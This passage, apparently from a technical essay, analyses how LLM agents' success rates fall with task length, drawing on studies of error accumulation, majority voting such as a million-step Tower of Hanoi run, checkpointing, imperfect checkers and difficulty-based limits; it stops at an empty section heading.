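Self-conditioning does not by itself make the success curve steeper. If the first error ruins a task, later errors do not change the outcome. On such a task, the curve can steepen only if accuracy falls before the model has made any errors, and the largest models in the experiment showed hardly any such decline over 100 turns.

The effect matters when a task can still succeed after its first error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models such a task with three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and irreversibly failed. Suppose that a clean run has a 1% chance of contamination at each step, and that a contaminated run never recovers and has a 5% chance of failing at each step. The hazard rate starts at zero, because a run has to be contaminated before it can fail, and rises towards 1% per step. The success rate is about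 90% at 25 steps and 10% at 250.

The ratio is therefore about 10, compared with 22 for a constant hazard rate. When both probabilities are small, it cannot fall below about 7. One round of contamination gives the agent a fairly safe start followed by a gradual decline. A sharp threshold would require damage to build up over many stages, with each mistake bringing the run closer to failure.

In this model, if contaminated runs recover to the clean state on 45% of steps, the long-run hazard rate falls from 1% to about 0.1%. Real agents seem to recover much less reliably. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that across 2,518 runs, agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes what appears to be the same collection of runs. Most are tasks in a computer terminal,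 and the rest are software repairs and biological data analyses. They average between 10 and 33 steps, depending on the benchmark.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that the agent had repeated earlier mistakes until the run collapsed in roughly 20% of failed runs on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are subjective judgements about failed runs only, so they do not establish how the same agents would have done without earlier mistakes in their history. An agent's mistakes can also persist outside its context, for example in a file it has wrongly edited, and thinking afresh at each step does not repair the file.

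### How steep is the "accuracy cliff"?

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* that accuracy on repetitive tasks stays high when the tasks are short, then collapses around a characteristic length. They call this collapse an accuracy cliff. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, all without tools, to shift every letter in a string by one place in the alphabet, add two long numbers, or multiply strings of Pauli matrices, a symbolic calculation from quantum mechanics. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right, and most lengths had about 100 problems.

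The exponential curve fitted far worse than the alternatives on all 19 combinations of model and task. Hou and colleagues instead used the formula

S(N) = exp(−bN·a^(N−1))

where N is the number of positions, b is the error rate on a single position and a is the factor by which each added position raises the error rate. With a = 1 the curve is exponential. The fitted values of a ran from 1.003 to 1.10, which is enough to bend the curve strongly over dozens or hundreds of positions. The length at 50% success ranged from 7 letters for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The data do not favour this particular formula, however. A Weibull curve fitted best in 14 of the 19 cases.

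Whether the drop deserves to be called a cliff is a separate matter. Hou and colleagues measured its width as the distance between the lengths at 80% and 20% success, divided by the length at 50%. For an exponential curve this width is exactly 2. Converting their widths into Weibull curves makes them comparable with the sharpness ratio:

| Curve | Width of the drop | Equivalent Weibull shape | Ratio of lengths at 10% and 90% success |
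|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Widest of the 19 curves | 1.55 | 1.3 | about 12 |
| Narrowest of the 19 curves | 0.61 | 3.1 | about 2.7 |

The widest curve is only somewhat steeper than an exponential. Even on the narrowest, task length must nearly triple for the success rate to fall from 90% to 10%. "Steep slope" would describe most of these curves better than "cliff".

Hou and colleagues found that accuracy falls faster than an exponential as problems get longer, and they conclude that errors at different positions influence one another. This does not follow, because each point on their curves comes from separate problems of a fixed length. A model might be less accurate on every letter of a 40-letter string, including the first, than on every letter of a ten-letter string. The curve would then fall faster than an exponential even if the errors within each string were independent.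 The researchers also put ten problems into each prompt, so adding one letter to each problem made the whole reply ten letters longer.

Hou and colleagues propose a model from statistical physics in which every position in the string interacts randomly with every other. The model produces a steep drop only if the interactions stay equally strong as the string grows. The drop disappears under the scaling that physicists normally use. Hou and colleagues present the model as a description and say that the mechanism is still an open question.

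Their strongest evidence against a constant hazard rate is that splitting problems into pieces helps, which it would not do if the rate were constant. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied Pauli strings, its 50% length rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Starting a new piece, like restarting the Patriot's clock, seems to undo some of the deterioration. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because, even when both pieces were right, it made a mistake in joining them 18% of the time.

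Copying provides a sharper example. *SepSeq* (2026) reports that one Qwen3 model copied every list of up to 256 numbers correctly, but only 14% of lists of 257 to 512 numbers and none of the longest ones. No exponential curve comes close to fitting these results. But long inputs may differ from short ones in more than length. *Staying on Task* (2026) attributes failures in long transcription-like tasks to the input format and the difficulty of individual items as well as to context length.

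### Which part of the work deteriorates

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored three parts of the same task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to (1) increase a counter by one, (2) add two numbers and copy a code, and (3) flag any code repeated from 5 to 300 records earlier. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines and calculated a hazard rate for each part, the chance of an error given no earlier error in that part.

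The counter never failed in 8,000 steps on either machine. Errors in processing the current record stayed near 0.4% per step on the first machine, although the data are also consistent with a roughly twofold rise. The hazard rate for errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards.

Some of this rise comes from the task's design, because a repeat from 150 or 300 records earlier can only occur late. Repeats from 5 or 40 records earlier occurred in both halves, and the model did not miss them more often as the task went on. But false alarms increased sharply. On the first machine, the model wrongly flagged one of 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 of 3,740 after it, which is consistent with growing confusion among the codes it had already seen.

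Self-conditioning does not seem to explain the whole rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the hazard rate for duplicates still rose from about 0.1% to 1.3% on the first machine. This is weak evidence, though, because each machine had only five late errors.

A late rise in the hazard rate may hardly show in the success curve. If a task required the model to process every record correctly and recognise every duplicate, the combined hazard rate would be roughly 0.6% per step over the first 200 steps, so about 70% of runs would fail before the rise began. Deterioration produces a sharp threshold only when the early error rate is low enough for most runs to last until the deterioration begins.

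Serval also added ten to the counter's value in the model's history. All 20 runs carried the wrong value forward, but when each later message included the correct value, all 20 returned to it within two steps. Inserting a block of irrelevant text before every record made the counter fail in all 20 runs on both machines. The contents of the context can therefore greatly affect performance even on a trivial subtask.

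The larger Qwen3 models recognised duplicates much more reliably. After step 173, the hazard rate was 1.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for the 14-billion and 0.05% for the 32-billion. Five of the largest model's 20 runs broke some rule within 25 steps and six finished without a mistake, which looks more like the early part of a bathtub curve than like wear. That pattern is not statistically significant under Serval's strictest correction. All these results come from one researcher's synthetic task and one family of models.

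### Geometric decline and threshold shapes

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) compared three shapes: a geometric curve (the exponential counted in steps), a threshold and a straight line. Nine models attempted four synthetic tasks of 2 to 32 steps, in 10,664 runs in total. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The others had a threshold shape, in which strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length. The study is a single-author preprint, and most of its models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old by the time it appeared.

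In the most agent-like task, the model follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at each step to discover the next link. Several of these results do not look geometric:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
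| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in 87% of runs at eight steps. A geometric law would then predict 76% at 16 steps, but the actual rate was 13%. Qwen2.5 7B's success rate rose between 4 and 16 steps, which none of the three declining curves can explain. All the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per entry. With so few runs and at most five lengths, the comparison can only rule out curves that are badly wrong.

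Mittal also reports that the hazard rate rises during a run, based on a fall in average accuracy per step from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. But this average includes steps taken after the first error, so it doesn't measure the hazard rate. If agents rarely recover, average accuracy falls as more runs go wrong, even if the hazard rate stays constant. For example, with a hazard rate of 2% at every step and no recovery, average accuracy over a 30-step task would fall from 90% in the first third to 60% in the last.

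To find out whether the number of steps or the length of the context causes the decline, Mittal shortened the context while keeping the number of steps the same. Success then fell faster as tasks got longer, and Mittal concluded that the number of steps is the cause. Sinha and colleagues instead found that a shorter history helped. The likely reason is that their running total preserves everything the model needs, while shortening the context in Mittal's tasks also removed some of the model's own earlier reasoning. Mittal's test therefore does not isolate the effect of context length. Other evidence suggests that a full context is not always the cause. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, every model had runs that derailed, and according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* the breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up.

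Mittal's projections for other benchmarks are inconsistent with the geometric law. They start from a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and predict 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. Reaching 42% at eight steps would require a per-step reliability of about 0.90, and reaching 24% at 100 steps would require 0.986. Averaging over models and tasks with very different reliabilities could produce a long tail like this, but no single reliability would then describe the curve.

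More recent models show both gradual and abrupt declines. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code that simulates three-dimensional scenes, groups scores by the number of steps to simulate. On one type of task, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around five steps. The same model declined more gradually when it worked through the coding agent Claude Code, as did OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and by 13 steps both were at roughly a fifth of their scores on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Where a model breaks down therefore depends partly on the software around it. Because the benchmark uses different tasks for different numbers of steps, it cannot show whether scores fall because errors accumulate or because the tasks are harder.

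## Checking, retrying and recovering from errors

An agent can still succeed after an error if it corrects the error in time or the task can tolerate it. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) models agents that delegate work to one another. Like the series model, it counts any error in the context as total failure. The paper calls this too harsh for long contexts, where one wrong fact usually does not ruin the result.

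If an agent repairs the same fraction r of its errors throughout a task, the success curve stays exponential and the half-life grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Raising r from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the half-life. This assumes that the repairs do no damage.

### When repairs cause new errors

A programmer who fixes one bug sometimes introduces another. Let R be the average number of new errors each repair causes. One error then leads to R new errors, whose repairs cause R² more, and so on. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number to tell whether an infection will spread.

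If R is below 1, the total is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), and every chain of repairs eventually ends. If R is above 1, some chains never end, although others die out by luck. When the number of new errors per repair follows a Poisson distribution, a chain runs on forever with probability s, where s = 1 − e^(−Rs). For an agent that notices every error and makes one original error per hour, this gives:

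| R | Repairs per original error | Chance that a chain never ends | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | unlimited |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | unlimited |
| 1.05 | no finite average | 9% | 7.4 h |
| 1.2 | no finite average | 31% | 2.2 h |
| 2 | no finite average | 80% | 52 min |

The threshold at R = 1 is in the agent's skill, not in task length. An agent with R just below 1 can finish a task of any length if it has unlimited time. If R is just above 1, the success rate still falls exponentially with task length, because a runaway chain of errors is as likely to start in the tenth hour as in the first. A small improvement in repair skill could therefore greatly lengthen an agent's time horizon without producing a sharp threshold in its success curve.

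An agent that misses some of its errors always has a finite half-life. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of steps, misses one error in ten, and fails if it misses any. If its repairs never introduce new errors, its hazard rate is 0.1% per step. If each repair has a 50% chance of introducing another error, the rate rises to about 0.18%.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a computer could work reliably if each of its parts sometimes failed. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that it could, because animal brains perform long chains of computation with noisy components. His solution relied on redundancy. According to *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007), he discovered in 1956 that majority gates can compute reliably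 if they are not too noisy.

A majority gate takes three copies of a signal, each either 0 or 1, and outputs the value that at least two of them share. Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability x, independently of the others, and that the gate itself flips its output with probability ε. At least two copies are wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³, so the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

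If the gates err 1% of the time and the original copies 10% of the time, the error rate falls to 3.7% after one layer of gates and 1.4% after two, and settles at 1.03%. If the gates err 20% of the time, the error rate instead rises to 22% after one layer and 27% after two, and settles at 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

For three-input majority gates, the limit is a gate error rate (ε) of 1/6, or about 17%. When the copies are only slightly better than chance, each layer multiplies their advantage by 1.5(1 − 2ε), which exceeds 1 only if ε is below 1/6. Five-input majority gates raise the limit to 23%. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) describes later work by Hajek and Weller and by Evans and Schulman, which showed that reliable computation is possible if and only if the noise is below such a limit.

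Von Neumann's design alternates between computing and correcting, which keeps errors from accumulating. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes the number of extra gates as modest. *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010) points out that the correction also takes time, since a signal must pass through more layers. Like R = 1, the noise limit is a condition on the quality of the parts. Good enough parts can support a computation of any length if the designer adds more copies as the computation gets longer.

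### Voting until one answer leads

An AI system can get redundant copies of a step by asking the model the same question several times. A simple rule is to keep asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. With only two possible answers, each vote right with probability p and independent of the rest, the rule picks the right answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and the original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. For p = 0.99, each additional vote in the required lead multiplies the odds by 99:

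| Required lead | Chance of a wrong decision | Average votes per step | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 1 | 69 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | 6,794 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 673,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 67 million |

Doing about three times the work makes the achievable task nearly 10,000 times as long. The remaining risk is the same at every step, so the probability of success still falls exponentially as the task gets longer.

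When a step has two possible answers, voting makes an agent less reliable if it is usually wrong. If p is 0.45, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right decision to 35%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to 12%. With more than two possible answers, the right one only needs to be more likely than each wrong one for voting to help. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that, as the number of samples grows, a vote converges on the right answer in that case, but almost always misses it if a wrong answer is more likely.

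Votes from the same model may also share errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this as a hidden state that occurs with some probability and changes every voter's error rate. If one step in 1,000 triggers a state that makes every voter usually wrong, a million-step task will contain about 1,000 steps where voting is more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

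*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate that remains no matter how many agents vote. If every voter is right 99% of the time and the underlying correlation between them is 0.5, a majority vote with unlimited voters still errs about once in 2,000 decisions. The task length with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps for a single voter to about 1,400. At a correlation of 0.9, it rises to only about 100.

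### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this kind of voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks, and Meyerson and colleagues required every move to be correct.

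Single models fail at much smaller versions. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by Cognizant, whose lab led the work, recounts an Apple study in which reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a chart of success by number of disks shows task length on a logarithmic scale. On such a chart, even a constant error rate would produce a steep drop, with success falling from 90% to 10% within four or five disks. Total failure at nine disks would be steeper still if the models were reliable at six. At a constant error rate, an agent that solved six disks 90% of the time would solve nine disks 43% of the time.

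Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. Each prompt contained a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. No prompt contained a long history, so the context could not deteriorate as the task went on. In tests on sampled steps, the error rate was about the same for large and small numbers of disks.

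They then used the measured error rates to calculate the lead and the cost needed for a 95% chance of a perfect solution. Meyerson and colleagues give these projections, among others:

| Model | Errors per step | Required lead | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |
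| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none is enough | – |

They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, partly because OpenAI's service was more dependable than the one that hosted gpt-oss-20B. The full run completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. At 0.22% errors per step, the same model without voting would have an even chance of failing within 315 moves. According to the voting formula, a lead of two votes would leave about five wrong moves in the whole task, and a lead of three would leave about 0.01. The perfect run fits this prediction, but a system that succeeded only half the time could easily produce one too.

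*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) attributes the result to redundancy that reduces errors to a floor near zero, much as von Neumann's gates do. Two features of the puzzle make reducing errors this way unusually easy.

In the main experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, the Towers of Hanoi task was already broken into steps. A known strategy determines every move, and the position of the disks gives each call the information it needs to apply that strategy. Correct answers also match exactly, so a program can count them as votes. Two correct pieces of software may have no line in common, so someone would have to judge whether they are equivalent before counting them as votes for the same answer. Meyerson and colleagues call following a known plan "execution" and devising one "insight", and their main experiment tests only execution. In a preliminary experiment, agents also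 had to work out how to break up multiplication problems. With enough votes, they solved all the five-digit problems and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit ones.

The other is that errors were nearly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. Independent errors would be expected to give this result, but it would also be unsurprising if the model almost always failed on as many as three steps in 10,000, or about 300 in the whole puzzle. The full run did contain some unusually difficult steps, such as step 10,241, where the system needed 18 votes to reach a decision. In the printed examples of wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

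To reduce such shared errors, the system discarded every response that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and asked again. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them and the badly formatted ones reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. The authors think this filter may be critical on tasks with many steps.

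### Checkpoints

Voting requires several answers to the same question, while a checkpoint requires only a way to tell whether the work so far is right. If it is, the agent can save it and later return to that point instead of starting again.

An agent with a one-hour half-life has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing an unbroken ten-hour task, so it needs 1,024 attempts on average. At a skilled human's pace, that would take 10,240 hours if every attempt ran to the end. Suppose instead that an instant, perfect checker examines the work every half hour and the agent repeats only the pieces that fail. The agent completes each piece with probability 2^(−0.5), or 71%, so it needs 1.41 attempts per piece on average. The twenty pieces take about 14 hours.

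| Length of each piece | Attempts per piece | Hours with free checks | Hours if each check takes 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 h | 1,024 | 10,240 | 10,291 |
| 5 h | 32 | 320 | 323 |
| 2 h | 4 | 40 | 41 |
| 1 h | 2 | 20 | 21 |
| 30 min | 1.41 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| 15 min | 1.19 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| 6 min | 1.07 | 10.7 | 16.1 |

With perfect checks and unlimited retries, the agent eventually completes a task of any length. The work required grows in proportion to the length, whereas without checkpoints it doubles with each hour added to the task.

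The saving comes from the checks, because splitting a task without them helps only if the within-task shape k is above 1. If k is below 1, it lowers the success rate, because each fresh start brings back the high early hazard. An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon and k = 0.6 would complete 6% of ten-hour tasks in one go, but only 0.01% if a fresh copy took over every half hour. Perfect checks would nearly remove this disadvantage, since the task would take 15.8 hours, compared with 14.1 hours at k = 1.

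When checks take time, too many of them waste more work than they save. Engineers face the same problem with supercomputers, which save their state regularly in case they crash. If saving takes time C and the computer saves once every period T, it spends a fraction C/T of its time on saving. A crash destroys half a period's work on average, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) explains, so if crashes are μ apart on average, they waste a fraction T/(2μ). The total is smallest when the two fractions are equal:

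T = √(2Cμ)

This is the Young-Daly rule. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) gives a version in which the period also includes the saving time C, and Daly's refinement adds downtime and recovery time to μ.

For an agent with a one-hour half-life, μ is 87 minutes and the best interval between three-minute checks is about 15 minutes, shorter than the 23 minutes the rule recommends. The rule is too long because a crash is noticed immediately and loses half a piece of work on average, while an agent's error is found only at the next check, so the whole piece is lost. With that change, the rule becomes roughly √(Cμ), or 16 minutes. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) found that slow detection leaves the original rule unchanged, but in its model the extra time lost to each error is the same whatever the interval, whereas here it grows with the interval.

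Under either version, an agent with four times the half-life needs checks half as often. The rule also assumes every check costs the same and the system returns to the last consistent checkpoint. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) points out that both assumptions fail for some programs that create new tasks as they run. For an agent, later checks may take longer because there is more work to review.

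Human review can easily take more time than it saves. If a person needs half an hour to check each piece, the agent with a one-hour half-life needs 9.4 hours of review to complete the ten-hour task, even if the pieces are the best length. The reviewer could have done the task in about the same time.

Checkpoints can also create a sharp threshold in length when the number of retries is limited. Suppose the agent may make at most 40 half-hour attempts in total, and completes 28 pieces on average, with a standard deviation of about three. Its success rate is about 90% on tasks of 12.5 hours and falls to 10% at just over 16 hours. The ratio between these lengths is 1.3, compared with 22 for the same agent without checkpoints. The success rate falls because the agent runs out of attempts, so a sharp threshold in a benchmark with a fixed budget could come from the budget rather than from any deterioration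 in the agent.

### Checks that miss errors and pieces that no retry can solve

Suppose that an attempt at a piece succeeds with probability g, and that the checker accepts every good piece but also passes a fraction m of the bad ones. The agent repeats the piece until the checker accepts it, at which point the piece is right with probability

g / (g + (1 − g)m)

For the ten-hour task in half-hour pieces, g is 0.71, which gives:

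| Bad pieces that the checker passes | Success on the ten-hour task | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | unlimited |
| 1% | 92% | 84 h |
| 10% | 44% | 8.5 h |
| 30% | 10% | 3 h |
| all | 0.1% | 1 h |

With a slightly imperfect checker, reliability again declines exponentially, but with a longer half-life. More frequent checks help little. Even if it checked continuously, a checker that misses 10% of errors could extend the half-life only to ten hours, the same as if the agent repaired 90% of its errors.

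False alarms waste time and also make the task more likely to fail. If the checker that misses 10% of bad pieces also rejects half of the good ones, success on the ten-hour task falls from 44% to 20%, because each extra attempt is another chance for a bad piece to get through. Hard pieces have the same effect because they also need more attempts. When only 1% of attempts at a piece are right, more than 90% of the results this checker accepts are wrong, even if it never rejects a good one.

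Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. *DIANOIA* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate that remains when reviewers are partly correlated. Three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 0.1%. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, they would miss 2.1%, about twenty times as many.

How reliably work can be checked depends on the task. *DIANOIA* classes short programming exercises as fully verifiable, since a computer can run the program against tests. It classes school and competition maths problems as only partially verifiable, and many open-ended tasks have no external verifier. Even for programming, incomplete tests can pass some faulty programs.

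A check on each piece can also miss an error that all the pieces share. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives an example from tax. If an agent puts a transaction in the wrong category at the start, the mistake can bias its later conclusions about jurisdiction, tax rate and exemptions. Each later step might look right to a checker who accepts the category. Finally, an agent can make new mistakes when it joins the pieces, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the experiments by Hou and colleagues.

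An agent may have no chance of solving some pieces. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* shows that unlimited attempts with a perfect selector solve all the problems the agent has some chance of solving, and no others. If 2% of half-hour pieces are unsolvable for an agent, it can complete at most 67% of ten-hour tasks, however often it retries. A perfect checker would reject every attempt at an unsolvable piece. A checker that misses 10% of errors would accept a wrong result after ten attempts on average, and the agent would carry on as if it had succeeded.

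### How well agents notice their own errors

The 2,518 agent runs described earlier and the self-checking test by Sinha and colleagues suggest that agents' own checks are much weaker than those of the ideal checker in these calculations.

In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, GPT-4.1 mini detected a problem but could not find its cause. At one step, the strategy called for the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The model listed three such moves, noted that there should be only one, and went back over the rules and the position several times. Each time, it correctly named disk 1 as the top disk on its peg but still treated disk 2, directly underneath, as free to move. It finally chose an illegal move with disk 2 and reached the 2,048-token limit before finishing its answer. The system discards such responses and samples new ones because a fresh attempt is more useful than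 repeating the same faulty reasoning.

Agents can recover much better when the correct information comes from outside, as it did when Serval's messages included the right counter value. That case was very favourable because the agent only had to copy a number. An agent that sees a failed software test still has to find the fault and fix it without breaking anything else.

Neither Serval nor Sinha and colleagues counted the new errors that agents introduced while repairing old ones, so their experiments do not show whether R is above or below 1. To measure R, researchers would have to plant known errors in unfinished work, let agents repair them, and count the errors that remain and any new ones.

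## Limits set by difficulty

Retrying does not help if a task contains a step the agent cannot do. If long tasks contain such steps more often than short ones, the success rate falls with length even for an agent that makes no mistakes on the rest of the work.

Reliability engineers describe failures of this kind with the stress-strength model, in which a part survives if its strength exceeds the load on it and breaks otherwise. Suppose a factory makes hooks with an average strength of 100 kg and a standard deviation of 6 kg, and customers hang loads that average 80 kg with a standard deviation of 8 kg. If both follow a normal distribution, the margin between strength and load averages 20 kg with a standard deviation of 10 kg, so 97.7% of the hooks hold. Half of them hold if the average load is 100 kg, and 2.3% if it is 120 kg. Strength in this model does not change with time, so a hook that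 held its load yesterday will hold the same load today.

An AI agent's ability corresponds to strength, and a task's difficulty corresponds to load. The agent always completes tasks below its difficulty limit and always fails tasks above it.

### How sharp limits produce a smooth curve

Suppose that tasks get harder with the logarithm of their length, but that tasks of the same length also differ from one another. The difficulty D of a task can be expressed as the length of a typical task that is equally hard. A tricky ten-minute puzzle might have a difficulty of five hours. For a task of length t,

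ln D = ln t + e

where e is positive for tasks that are unusually hard for their length and negative for unusually easy ones. An agent with a limit of h completes the task if D is below h, which means that e is below ln h − ln t. If e follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal) with scale 1/β, the share of tasks that the agent completes is

S(t) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

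This is exactly the curve that METR fits. A smooth S-shaped curve can therefore come from an agent that has no partial chance of success on any single task. The slope β then measures how well length predicts difficulty:

| Slope β | Difficulty of the middle half of one-hour tasks | Ratio of lengths at 10% and 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 min to 4 h | 243 |
| 1.6 | 30 min to 2 h | 16 |
| 5 | 48 to 75 min | 2.4 |
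| 13 | 55 to 65 min | 1.4 |

A sharp threshold in length appears only when tasks of the same length are almost equally hard. In METR's original data, each doubling of length divided the odds of success by about 1.8, which corresponds to a β of nearly 0.9. On the stress-strength account, this means that tasks of the same length in METR's suite differ greatly in difficulty. Errors in timing the human workers explain only part of this spread. If 80% of the recorded lengths were within a factor of three of the true ones, and tasks were spread evenly over the logarithmic scale, the measured success rate of an agent with a perfectly sharp threshold would fall from 90% to 10% as length increased by a factor of about 9.

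Difficulty limits can also produce an exponential curve. Suppose that obstacles the agent can never overcome are scattered at random through the work, and that half of all one-hour stretches have none. The agent then completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks, just as it would with a constant hazard rate. But here the agent would fail the same tasks on every run. The success curve is the same in both cases, but checking whether repeated runs fail on the same tasks can help distinguish them.

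### Item-response theory

Exam designers use the same idea under the name of item-response theory. In a common version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker candidates. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If the person's ability is two units higher, the chance is 88% when a = 1 and 99.97% when a = 4.

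METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) presents the time-horizon curve as a special case of this model. The agent's ability is ln h, a task's difficulty is ln t, and the discrimination is β. The important difference is that METR bases difficulty on the time people need, whereas an exam designer estimates it from candidates' answers, so a short exam question can turn out to be very hard. In METR's version, any task that is harder or easier for AI than expected from its length adds to the scatter.

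Neither the time horizon nor item-response theory determines whether a 70% success rate means a 70% chance of success on every question or certain success on 70% of them.

### Apple's four puzzles

Testing for a difficulty limit requires tasks whose difficulty researchers can adjust. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple study mentioned earlier, used four puzzles and made each one harder by adding pieces:

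| Puzzle | Goal | Moves needed at size n |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg without placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n talent agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 at n = 3, then roughly linear |
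| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one interleaved stack | roughly linear |

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the version that does not reason at length. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked the moves, and one wrong move failed the whole attempt.

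Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles got larger. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect at five disks (31 moves) and failed almost completely from eight disks (255 moves). Its error rate per move seems to depend on the size of the puzzle, since a constant rate does not fit these results. Even if the model's true success rate at five disks was only 89%, a constant error rate would give 38% at eight. The model also sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with ten.

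The number of moves was an even worse guide to difficulty across different puzzles. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that needed only 10 to 25. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples in training.

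The models' reasoning effort, measured in thinking tokens, at first grew with the size of the puzzle. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, it began to fall, although the models were mostly well below their token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see it as a limit on how far extra thinking can help. But the reasoning might also be shorter because the model has already assessed the puzzle as unsolvable. According to The Decoder, a Spanish team that repeated parts of the study found that token use closely tracks a model's internal estimate of whether a solution is possible.

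### Output limits, impossible puzzles and supplied algorithms

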